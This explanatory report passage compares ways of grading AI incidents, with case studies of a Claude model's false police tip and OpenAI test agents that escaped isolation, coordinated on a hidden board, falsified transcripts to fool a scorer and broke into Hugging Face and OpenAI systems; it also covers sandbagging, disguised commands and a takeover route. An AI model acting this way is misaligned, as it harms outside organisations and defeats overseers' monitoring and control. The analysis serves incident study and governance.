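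On METR's axes, the lack of concealment would keep the deception score low. The overreach score is harder to settle, because the models' instructions described a simulation, but the systems they entered were real. Anthropic tested how much this mattered by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This weakens the argument that the model attacked only because it misunderstood the situation. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic has an interest in grading its own incidents leniently, but it has published the transcript so that others can analyse it.

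OpenAI assigns severity levels when it reviews the coding agents its staff use. In March 2026 it said that it sends higher-severity cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. It had found agents that disguised commands to get past monitors, called other versions of themselves to get around restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet, and tried to manipulate users by inserting instructions into their replies. It had not found real-world sabotage, scheming or "sandbagging" (deliberately performing below one's ability).

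OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how the levels differ or which of these examples ranked highest. The order would depend on what OpenAI cares about most. An uploaded file could expose the company's secrets, while a disguised command might do no damage but shows an agent evading its overseers. The 30-minute limit also ties the grade to a response, so a reviewer usually has to look at a case before knowing what harm resulted.

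Other groups use conduct to grade the overall situation. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), applies a five-level warning scale for loss of control, starting at Level 0. IST distinguishes "indicators", behaviours that would be worrying if observed, from "indications", documented evidence that those behaviours are happening. It placed a group of recent incidents at Level 2 because they combined several such behaviours, including deception, manipulation, scheming and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. A shared warning level could help a government decide how alert to be, but it can't show an investigator which incident to look at first.

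### Reporting an event before anyone is hurt

OpenAI can choose how quickly to review its own agents. A general rule can apply a similar idea through a pre-harm trigger, which makes an event reportable or urgent before anyone has confirmed harm.

Public health has used such triggers for years. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes the World Health Organization's "always notify" list as its clearest precedent. A country must notify the organisation of any case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new type of influenza that spreads between people, without first assessing how severe it is. Even a single case of smallpox in a patient who recovers counts, because waiting for deaths would leave other countries less time to prepare.

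California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, sets a narrower trigger for reporting. It requires developers of the largest AI models, which it calls "frontier" models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of incident.

| Critical safety incident | Harm required |
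|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None |

The deception clause applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around that company's controls or monitoring. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so a company doesn't have to report deception that its own testers deliberately provoked.

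The differences between the clauses can produce odd results. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the clause on weights doesn't apply. If a model runs outside its developer's control for a week and engineers recover it before anyone is injured, the clause on loss of control doesn't apply. But if the model fooled its developer's monitors to get out, the developer might have to report the incident for the deception alone.

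Whether a company must report what a model did under SB 53 depends partly on a forecast of harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A company that catches a model falsifying a log therefore has to decide whether this makes such a disaster materially more likely, and two companies could reasonably disagree.

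The clause probably wouldn't cover the agent in the database example, because the agent deceived a customer and the clause covers only deception against the developer. Even if the agent had been working inside the company that built it, a rewritten log about $40,000 of records would be modest evidence of a risk to 50 lives.

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report. The duty covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, although the law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

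The report must explain why the incident qualifies, but it doesn't need a severity grade. The state will receive the same kind of report whether a model briefly misled one monitor or spent months undermining several, provided both incidents meet the conditions. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised information on the incidents it has reviewed. These reports might give the first indication of how often developers use the deception clause.

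The EU's AI Act also relies on harm. According to Gomez and colleagues, a "serious incident" under the Act generally requires a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights counts without any harm threshold, but a company may find such a breach hard to detect in its monitoring data.

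The main argument for pre-harm triggers is that if the duty to report begins only with a confirmed injury, neither the developer nor the people who treat the injured have the information to start the process. A developer may know within hours that someone has stolen a model, but it cannot find out whether a stranger abroad later uses the copy to hurt somebody. Those treating the injured may never learn that a stolen model was involved.

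The main drawback of escalating on weak evidence is false alarms, which Gomez and colleagues acknowledge can cause unnecessary disruption and make people trust the process less. They would therefore limit immediate escalation to cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the harm.

### A test on ten incidents

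Gomez and colleagues, who work at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, built these ideas into a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They started with 27 possible criteria and reduced them to eight, which an assessor works through in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Is the system in scope?
3. Has the incident met a condition for immediate escalation?
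4. Is it part of a broader pattern, so that the assessor should add up the harm of several incidents?
5. Has harm in a recognised category reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on the MIT severity scale?
6. Does containing the incident, or responding to its spread across borders, require international coordination?
7. Has it done irreversible harm with consequences for other countries?
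8. Has a near miss or hazard exposed a danger that existing safeguards don't adequately control?

The third criterion is the pre-harm trigger. An assessor escalates at once if an AI has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The same applies if someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained, or if a developer can't confirm that it can intervene in, correct or shut down a system. Otherwise the assessor works through the rest of the list and classifies the incident as "escalate", "alert" or "discard". An alert means that other countries may need information or support, but not a full international mobilisation.

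The team tested the procedure on ten documented incidents.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Severe harm in several countries |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Spread across at least twelve jurisdictions |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
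| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| An autonomous agent publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Hazard that could grow |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed use of AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military use treated as out of scope |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard | AI outside the causal chain |
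| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A Russian-linked network seeded AI training data with propaganda | Escalate | Severe combined harm |

The military case shows how easily a rule about scope can hide severe harm. The team estimated its severity at level 5, the highest of the ten, but still discarded it. The framework itself does not propose excluding any field, and Gomez and colleagues suggest that assessors might refer such cases elsewhere instead of dropping them.

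The case closest to a misaligned AI involves an autonomous agent. In February 2026, an AI coding agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent researched him and published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". Gomez and colleagues classified this as "strategic misalignment".

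The team judged that the developer could still have intervened, so the immediate trigger did not apply. The harm to one man's reputation was level 2 or 3, too low to escalate, and it did not spread across borders. The incident qualified for an alert only under the last criterion, because the team reasoned that retaliation against human oversight could reach level 4 or 5 if many agents did it.

The alert criterion fits this case poorly, although an alert seems a sensible result. The criterion covers events that would have been severe if somebody had not narrowly averted them. Nobody averted the blog post, and the post itself was not severe. To reach an alert, the assessors had to imagine the same behaviour on a larger scale. As in the older safety scales, conduct affected the rating only through the harm forecast from it. The team acknowledged that the case tests whether severity of harm is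 the best first filter for new kinds of misalignment.

The "misalignment" label is also uncertain. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, and the agent may have written part of the document that defined its personality. Gomez and colleagues say they can't tell misalignment from misuse without the operator's data. If a person had told the agent to retaliate, it would have been following instructions.

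This may be one reason to keep intent out of a procedure for urgent decisions. The team rejected intent as a criterion because countries don't need to know it to decide whether to coordinate, and people can rarely establish it when an incident is first reported. The World Health Organization similarly requires notification whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Leaving intent out makes the trigger for loss of control easier to apply than California's deception clause, since engineers can test whether a shutdown command works without deciding whether the model meant to deceive them.

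The team recorded none of the ten real incidents as meeting a condition for immediate escalation. The pre-harm trigger applied only in invented variations, such as a version of the ricin plot in which an AI had helped make the poison. The test therefore shows that assessors can apply the rest of the procedure to real events, but gives little evidence on whether the trigger would work under pressure or how many false alarms it would cause. Gomez and colleagues also caution that ten incidents can't represent every type of risk, and that other assessors might judge them differently.

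### A false tip in Philadelphia

A small incident on 18 July 2026 was harder to grade than its damage would suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was working through an exercise in which it had to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police ask the public for information. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the model filled in a form falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

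*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a report that the false tip didn't seem to divert police resources. That would make it Negligible on the US military's scale.

The police took it more seriously. They objected that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", as quoted in the headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that they were also angry about the delay. Anthropic notified the department on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent the form.

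A conduct-based scale doesn't settle the disagreement, because whether the model overreached depends on where its task ended and whether it knew that. Anthropic had asked it to perform tasks on webpages, which could include filling in a form, but sending false information to detectives is much harder to defend as part of the exercise. The limit was clearer in a separate incident that Anthropic disclosed at the same time. Anderson reports that the model in that incident submitted forms to another government website instead of stopping before submission.

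Deception is just as hard to score. METR's deception axis measures what an agent does to avoid detection or conceal its actions, and METR designed its axes around an agent's relationship with the people who oversee it. The model misled the police, who don't oversee it, and a lie to an outsider can be visible in the transcript that the developer keeps. The false tip could therefore get a low deception score even though most people would call it deceptive.

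California's deception clause also covers only deception against the developer. Nobody died or was injured, so the other clauses don't seem to apply either. Under Gomez and colleagues' proposed procedure, an assessor could imagine a false tip that leads to the arrest of an innocent person, or thousands of agents flooding tip lines with invented evidence. But the Philadelphia tip didn't come close to either outcome, so a strict reading would probably discard it.

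There is still a good case for treating the incident as more than negligible. Tip lines work only if detectives can assume that most tips are sincere, and an automated system that easily produces false ones would erode that assumption long before any single tip did measurable damage. Mitchell also cites a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what its model had done. That delay is worrying too, though it concerns the company's oversight more than the model's behaviour. A rule like California's would not have shortened it, because the 15 days it gives developers start only at discovery.

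## One incident rated by damage, by attacker and by conduct

Earlier the same month, AI agents did far more damage than a false tip and left much more evidence. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of agents broke out of the test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. Both companies have published accounts, and outside researchers have read the agents' reasoning, which is enough evidence to grade the incident by damage, attacker and conduct.

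### What the agents did

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, or "flag", as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't give enough access. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol,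 which is publicly available.

The main events, in UTC, were:

- **8 July:** Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began leaving messages in an internal service for software packages. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.
- **9 July:** The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who hadn't used the specified flaw. They organised projects to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and one agent went on to hand out hundreds of assignments.
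- **10 July:** An agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them.
- **11 July:** Agents extracted data from a Hugging Face server early in the morning. By about 16:00 they were running their own commands there.
- **12 July:** At about 01:30, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why.
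- **13 July:** Hugging Face locked out the agents that remained.

About 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began.

OpenAI (2026) at first described the attack as an attempt to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, since they could already calculate the flags. OpenAI had never switched on the scorer check that the agents expected, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags on the first night.

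Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it discovered suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July. It had missed earlier signs. Staff traced a 27 June monitoring alert to agents using the package service as a message board during an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

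### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They estimate that these cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. They couldn't run the internal model themselves because OpenAI had withdrawn it, and they relied on OpenAI for data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They noted where it did so and stated that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

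They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

Many transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One described a change to a Hugging Face code repository without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The team worries that the summaries may be too charitable about deception and exaggerate how impressive the coordination was.

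The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. It did not examine the extent of the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A rating of the damage therefore has to rely on the two companies' accounts.

The ratings that follow are an illustrative application of the scales, not official grades from the US Department of Defense, NIST or METR.

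### Rated by damage

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and took a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. They modified one private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the change never reached the live product.

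Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and that its published software was clean. On 16 July the company was still checking whether the attack had affected customer or partner data. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and advised users to change their access tokens.

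OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also began to rebuild a compromised cluster and its database and storage. The company reported no effect on customer data or its products.

Neither company reported an injury or environmental damage, so the incident's grade on the military scale, MIL-STD-882E, depends on the financial loss, and neither has published a total cost. Suppose 30 employees across the two companies each spent ten working days on repairs, at $1,000 a day. The cost would be $300,000, which is Marginal. If 150 employees each spent 20 days, it would be $3 million, which is Critical. Since both companies rebuilt systems and hired outside specialists, Marginal is a reasonable minimum and Critical is plausible.

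Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported in late July that Hugging Face wanted $100 million worth of computing power and the agents' full records, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither. This much larger figure isn't an estimate of the loss, but if OpenAI had to pay it as compensation, the liability could move the incident to Catastrophic without any change in what the agents did.

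The grade for potential harm depends on how the assessor describes the hazard. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, judged the immediate consequences limited but noted that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. If the hazard is "agents escape a test and attack an outside organisation", that comparison is fair and the worst credible outcome is Catastrophic. The comparison is irrelevant if the hazard is "agents search Hugging Face for information about a benchmark", but the assessor would still have to consider the harm to Hugging Face's users if malicious code had gone live.

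### Rated by attacker

An assessor who treats the agents as an adversarial source can score their capability, intent and targeting on NIST's scales.

The agents' capability was High. They found and exploited previously unknown flaws, and hundreds of them worked together over several days. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). For agents that can replace a failed approach almost immediately, the failure rate matters much less than whether one attempt eventually succeeds, although so many failures would suggest a lack of skill in a human burglar.

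The agents repeatedly found new ways in, which could justify a rating of Very High. But OpenAI supplied the computing power, the long running times and an environment without the usual safeguards. Wijk and colleagues think the filters that OpenAI had switched off for GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have blocked many of the actions. The score therefore applies to the models together with the resources OpenAI gave them, and might be lower for the same models in a public product.

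Intent is harder to score because the agents had two victims. At Hugging Face, they wanted specific information and worked from inside its systems. They made some effort to hide, for example by labelling a malicious change as something harmless. That fits Moderate, whether they were looking for answers or details of the scorer. At OpenAI, they tried to corrupt the evaluation and conceal that they had done so. If testing models counts as one of OpenAI's core functions, the intent there was closer to High.

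Targeting also changed during the incident. The agents did not initially target Hugging Face as a company, but turned to it because it might hold something useful. From 11 July, targeting would score High because they pursued the company's cloud accounts, private network, code and internal messaging. They focused on it less after finding nothing that helped them trick the scorer.

OpenAI shut down the internal model and blocked ExploitGym. That should make a repeat of this attack less likely, but it should do much less to prevent attacks by other persistent models in similar tests.

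### Rated by conduct

The incident belongs well above the lowest tier on METR's overreach axis. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, but they got around the controls that kept them off the internet, used other people's credentials and broke into a company unrelated to their assignment. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical.

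The investigators' account doesn't support the highest tier, because it doesn't describe the agents resisting investigation or shutdown. When Hugging Face revoked their access, one agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that a credential had stopped working. OpenAI had closed the agents' earlier route on 5 and 6 July. New agents found another on 8 July, but they may not have known that anyone had tried to stop the earlier ones.

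The deception score depends largely on the transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, recorded at least one command that was not the one the agent had run. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records. This tampering goes further than anything in METR's incident catalogue, where no agent had effectively erased evidence from its logs. However, these agents falsified new entries, and the investigators didn't see any of them rewrite old ones.

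The alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In every case they saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. An automated scorer is still an overseer, so the tampering counts as deception. It could also have misled the investigators, who were reading the same transcripts. More thorough tampering would have been harder to find, and they can't rule out having missed some.

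The deception score is below the maximum for two reasons. The agents left their reasoning untouched and often stated in it exactly what they were planning. OpenAI also says its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI wasn't using those guardrails at the time, but a scale based on the oversight needed to catch an agent should still give this some weight.

A single score for the whole group also hides differences between agents. Altered transcripts were fairly rare, as far as the investigators could tell, and some agents on the board were trying to solve their tasks by the intended method. But nearly all the agents present when the attack began joined it. A company deciding whether to keep using a model would want to know both the worst conduct and how common it was.

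### Which facts move which grade

All three approaches would rank the incident above the $40,000 database loss. They differ most in how they treat facts the agents didn't control. The table changes one fact at a time and gives the likely effect on each rating.

| Change to the facts | Damage | Attacker | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops the run on the evening of 10 July | Almost none at Hugging Face | Targeting falls; capability changes little | Overreach falls somewhat; the agents have already escaped and begun planning to fool the scorer |
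| The agents learn on 8 July that the scorer doesn't read transcripts | Probably almost none | All three scores fall | Both scores fall, but the agents still cheat |
| Hugging Face had agreed to let the agents attack it | Some repair costs remain | Capability stays the same; intent towards Hugging Face no longer counts as hostile | Overreach falls sharply |
| An agent secretly rewrites its whole record to mislead investigators | Unchanged | Intent rises | Deception rises to or near the top |

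The damage depended heavily on the agents' mistake about the scorer. They were willing to cheat before they attacked Hugging Face, and if they had guessed one setting correctly, they would probably have been satisfied within hours and the damage grade would have been close to zero. Their conduct would also have looked milder, because nobody would have seen how far they were prepared to go. Conduct-based scales are less sensitive to luck than damage-based ones, but they can still grade only what an agent had reason and opportunity to do.

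The sudden stop on 12 July may also have been luck. If the coordinators had kept running, they might have copied more data in the day before Hugging Face shut them out. That would have increased the damage but added little evidence about the agents' willingness to attack.

### How serious was it?

OpenAI compared the incident with others by how far the agents got into someone else's systems. In a 28 July update, it said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the "platform-level compromise" of Hugging Face. It contrasted that compromise with the use of exposed credentials for individual accounts, including four accounts on four other services during the same incident. The agents relayed traffic through one of these accounts, stored data in another, and only read from the other two.

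Ranking intrusions by what the attacker reached is practical because security staff can often establish this before they know the cost or the motive, and control of a platform usually puts more people at risk than control of one account. But the ranking depends heavily on the victim's defences. An agent that tries to take over a platform and gets only one account would rank below an agent that tries the same thing against a company with weaker defences and succeeds.

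OpenAI wrote in September, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it had first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue but had since concluded that the models were using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It still called the incident the most severe activity of its kind that it had identified from its models.

Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, judged the incident by how close it came to a much larger disaster. She called it far more severe than earlier publicly documented cases of misalignment, in both the agents' motives and what they achieved. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months before, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

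She later described a route in which agents would first establish a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, then weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they could gain control of it. She based her comparison on the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their goals and their deception. In earlier cases, a single agent typically edited a test or opened an answer file. In this incident, more than a thousand agents worked on shared projects, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

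Cotra's comparison includes several facts that a damage grade leaves out, and the scale of the cooperation supports her view that the incident was a large step beyond earlier ones. Her 50% figure is much harder to defend as a measurement. It is a distance, not a probability, but she gave no units, and another expert could accept the same facts and choose 5%. Agents that cheat together on a test might also have no interest in keeping power after the test ends. The investigation didn't cover whether these agents would have done more serious harm under other conditions, so it can't settle such a disagreement.

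On Cotra's route, the events inside OpenAI matter more than the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI has to monitor its agents and shut them down. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. They also obtained credentials for the services that manage its secrets and access rights, and may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Agents running a different internal model had found keys and code left by the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, Cotra said, citing OpenAI's report, that these later agents had found the old message board and built on the work there.

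This compromise should also rank high by OpenAI's own test of reach. However, OpenAI's September comparison was about harm to third parties, and its technical report treats the internal activity as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. That separation makes sense for explaining how the agents got in there, but the internal compromise may be the more serious of the two when judging how well OpenAI could control its models, even if it cost less to repair.

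The public evidence about it is also weaker because it comes mainly from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent succeed in editing its past records by 13 July, but they can't rule out that agents later did so using the access those agents gained to OpenAI's infrastructure.

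## What counts as evidence of intent in an AI system

NIST's intent scale and METR's deception axis both require a judgement about what the Hugging Face agents were trying to do. A working definition is that a system intends a result if it would have acted differently had the action not led to that result. Applying this definition doesn't require settling whether AI models are conscious. Suppose a burglar breaks a window and the noise wakes the neighbours. He intended to get in, because he wouldn't have broken the window if there had been bars behind it. He didn't intend to wake the neighbours, since he would have broken it even if they had slept through the noise.

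By this definition, a thermostat intends to warm the room, in a minimal sense, because it leaves the heating off when the room is already warm. Calling this intention doesn't imply that the thermostat has feelings or deserves blame. The definition is more useful for a system that might be pursuing any of several results, because an observer can test each possibility separately.

### Two formal definitions

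Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, put the idea into mathematics. They assume an agent that gives every outcome a numerical value and picks the action with the highest expected value. To check whether it chose action *a* for the sake of result *R*, they compare *a* with an alternative, *b*, in an imagined world where *b* produces *R* as well. The agent intended *R* if:

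value of *a* ≤ value of *b* with *R* guaranteed

Once the agent can have *R* anyway, it has no further reason to prefer *a*. *R* must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would be enough to remove that reason. Without this rule, any side effect could count as intended if bundled with the real aim.

Suppose the agent in the database example values passing its test at 10, the effort of deleting the records at −1, and the company's money at 0. Deleting the records is then worth 9, and leaving them alone, which means failing the test, is worth 0.

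| What happens even if the agent leaves the records alone | Value of leaving them alone | Did the agent intend this result? |
|---|---|---|
| The test passes | 10 | Yes, because 10 is more than 9 |
| The records disappear some other way, so the test passes | 10 | Yes, as a means of passing |
| The company loses $40,000 some other way | 0 | No, because 0 is less than 9 |

The agent intended to destroy the records but not to cost the company money. The company might reasonably not care about this distinction. Lawyers have a broader concept, "indirect intent", that covers side effects a person knew were almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it may not want to kill the passengers, but indirectly intends their deaths.

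The simple version of the test fails when an agent has two reasons to act and either would have been enough. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. He would still have planted it if it could kill only one of them, so checking each death separately suggests that he intended neither. Their definition avoids this by treating both deaths as guaranteed together.

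The answer also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He values the money at 5, her approval at 3 and the work at −1, for a total of 7. If the alternative is to stay at home, he intends both results, because getting only the money (5) or only her approval (3) at home would not be enough to keep him there, but getting both (8) would. If the alternative is a job that pays the same but would please his parents rather than his girlfriend, he intends only to impress her. An assessor who judges an AI agent's intent should therefore state whether the comparison is with doing nothing, asking for permission or something else.

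*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps the core of this definition and corrects part of it. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of intending a specific outcome, an agent can intend something it can't influence. The paper's example is a video recommender that tries to maximise viewing time. If users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, that is the best outcome for the recommender, so the older definition counts it as intended. The newer definition counts only viewing that the recommender's choices cause.

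Ward and colleagues also proposed a version that doesn't require knowing the agent's values. An observer guarantees the result and checks whether the system changes its behavior. In one of their examples, a game-playing agent had learned to run to the right-hand end of a level, where there was always a coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end. The agent had seemed to be collecting coins in training, but getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for running to the end.

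Researchers tried the same test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Because its advice changed once help was coming, GPT-4 had, by this test, intended to get the user to seek medical help.

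In a third trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text described until the user mentioned C-4. Ward and colleagues also consider that the mention may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. The added sentence was meant to change only what the user already knew, but it probably also changed what GPT-4 noticed. Any test that works by editing a prompt can have this problem.

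### Four meanings of "on purpose"

Saying that an AI agent did something on purpose may mean any of four things, and one can be true without the others.

| What the agent may have | A way to check | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that it is breaking a rule | See whether it can state the rule and apply it to its own action | Its notes mention the instruction |
| An aim to deceive | See whether it still falsifies the record when nobody will rely on it | It rewrites the log |
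| A wish to pass the task | See whether it still breaks the rule when the task would pass anyway | Deletion lets its test pass |
| A lasting goal opposed to its overseers | See whether it works against them in unrelated tasks, with nothing to gain in the task itself | Unknown |

Much of the discussion of misaligned AI concerns what the system knew. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, calls a bad action "misalignment" if the system knew that it violated the user's intent and went ahead, and a "mistake" if the system did harm without realising it. Anthropic similarly asks whether a model that complied with a harmful request failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and proceeded. Knowledge is a sensible place to start, but it doesn't show what the system was trying to do, just as a driver who speeds to get a passenger to hospital knows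 the speed limit but isn't trying to undermine it.

An agent aimed to deceive only if it acted partly to give someone a false belief or to make an automated check return a false result. A false record alone does not show this, because a bug can produce one too.

The goal of passing the task explains much of what agents have done so far. METR (2026) concluded in a June progress report that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them. Such an agent may know the rule, break it and hide the evidence, which closely resembles hostility to its overseers. A lasting goal would carry over from one task to the next. If the apparent hostility instead ends with the task, overseers can probably reduce it by changing the tasks and how they score them.

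Evidence of a lasting goal has to come from more than one incident. Researchers use "propensity" to mean how readily a system would behave in a given way across situations, including ones that haven't arisen yet.

### Written reasoning

Most current AI agents write out some reasoning before they act. This reasoning is usually the quickest way to find out what an agent might have been trying to do, and it can be strong evidence that the agent knew the rule. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos that would be hard to explain as confusion. The model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

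An agent can also act on a belief without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues gave two training versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, tasks that tempted them to please an automated grader. The models wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, therefore, a model took such an action without mentioning a grader in its writing.

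A model may write a sentence that looks like a motive when it would have acted the same way without that sentence. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Macar and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people in a test and found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often the models did so.

A model's reasoning can be extensive and still leave its intent unclear. OpenAI found that, late in one training run, some models reasoned so elaborately about how they might be tested or rewarded that its researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment evaluation, or in training at all.

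### Varying the conditions

Changing the situation and running the agent again gives the evidence that most closely matches the definition of intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation of this kind into Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Kimi had to add an automatic check to some code and then save a small file, but the check blocked the save because the code already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. In its reasoning, it often mentioned how much work the errors would be.

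The investigators concluded that Kimi was avoiding work rather than misunderstanding its instructions. It used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. It also never advised another person in the same position to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood.

They then looked for signs that Kimi knew its developer would disapprove. They let it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work, since a narrow review would miss the workaround. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating, and they found no substantial evidence of misalignment. However, this test measures an aim to conceal, so an agent that knowingly breaks a rule and doesn't mind getting caught would pass. The investigators also warn that Kimi might have suspected a test or found the choice confusing.

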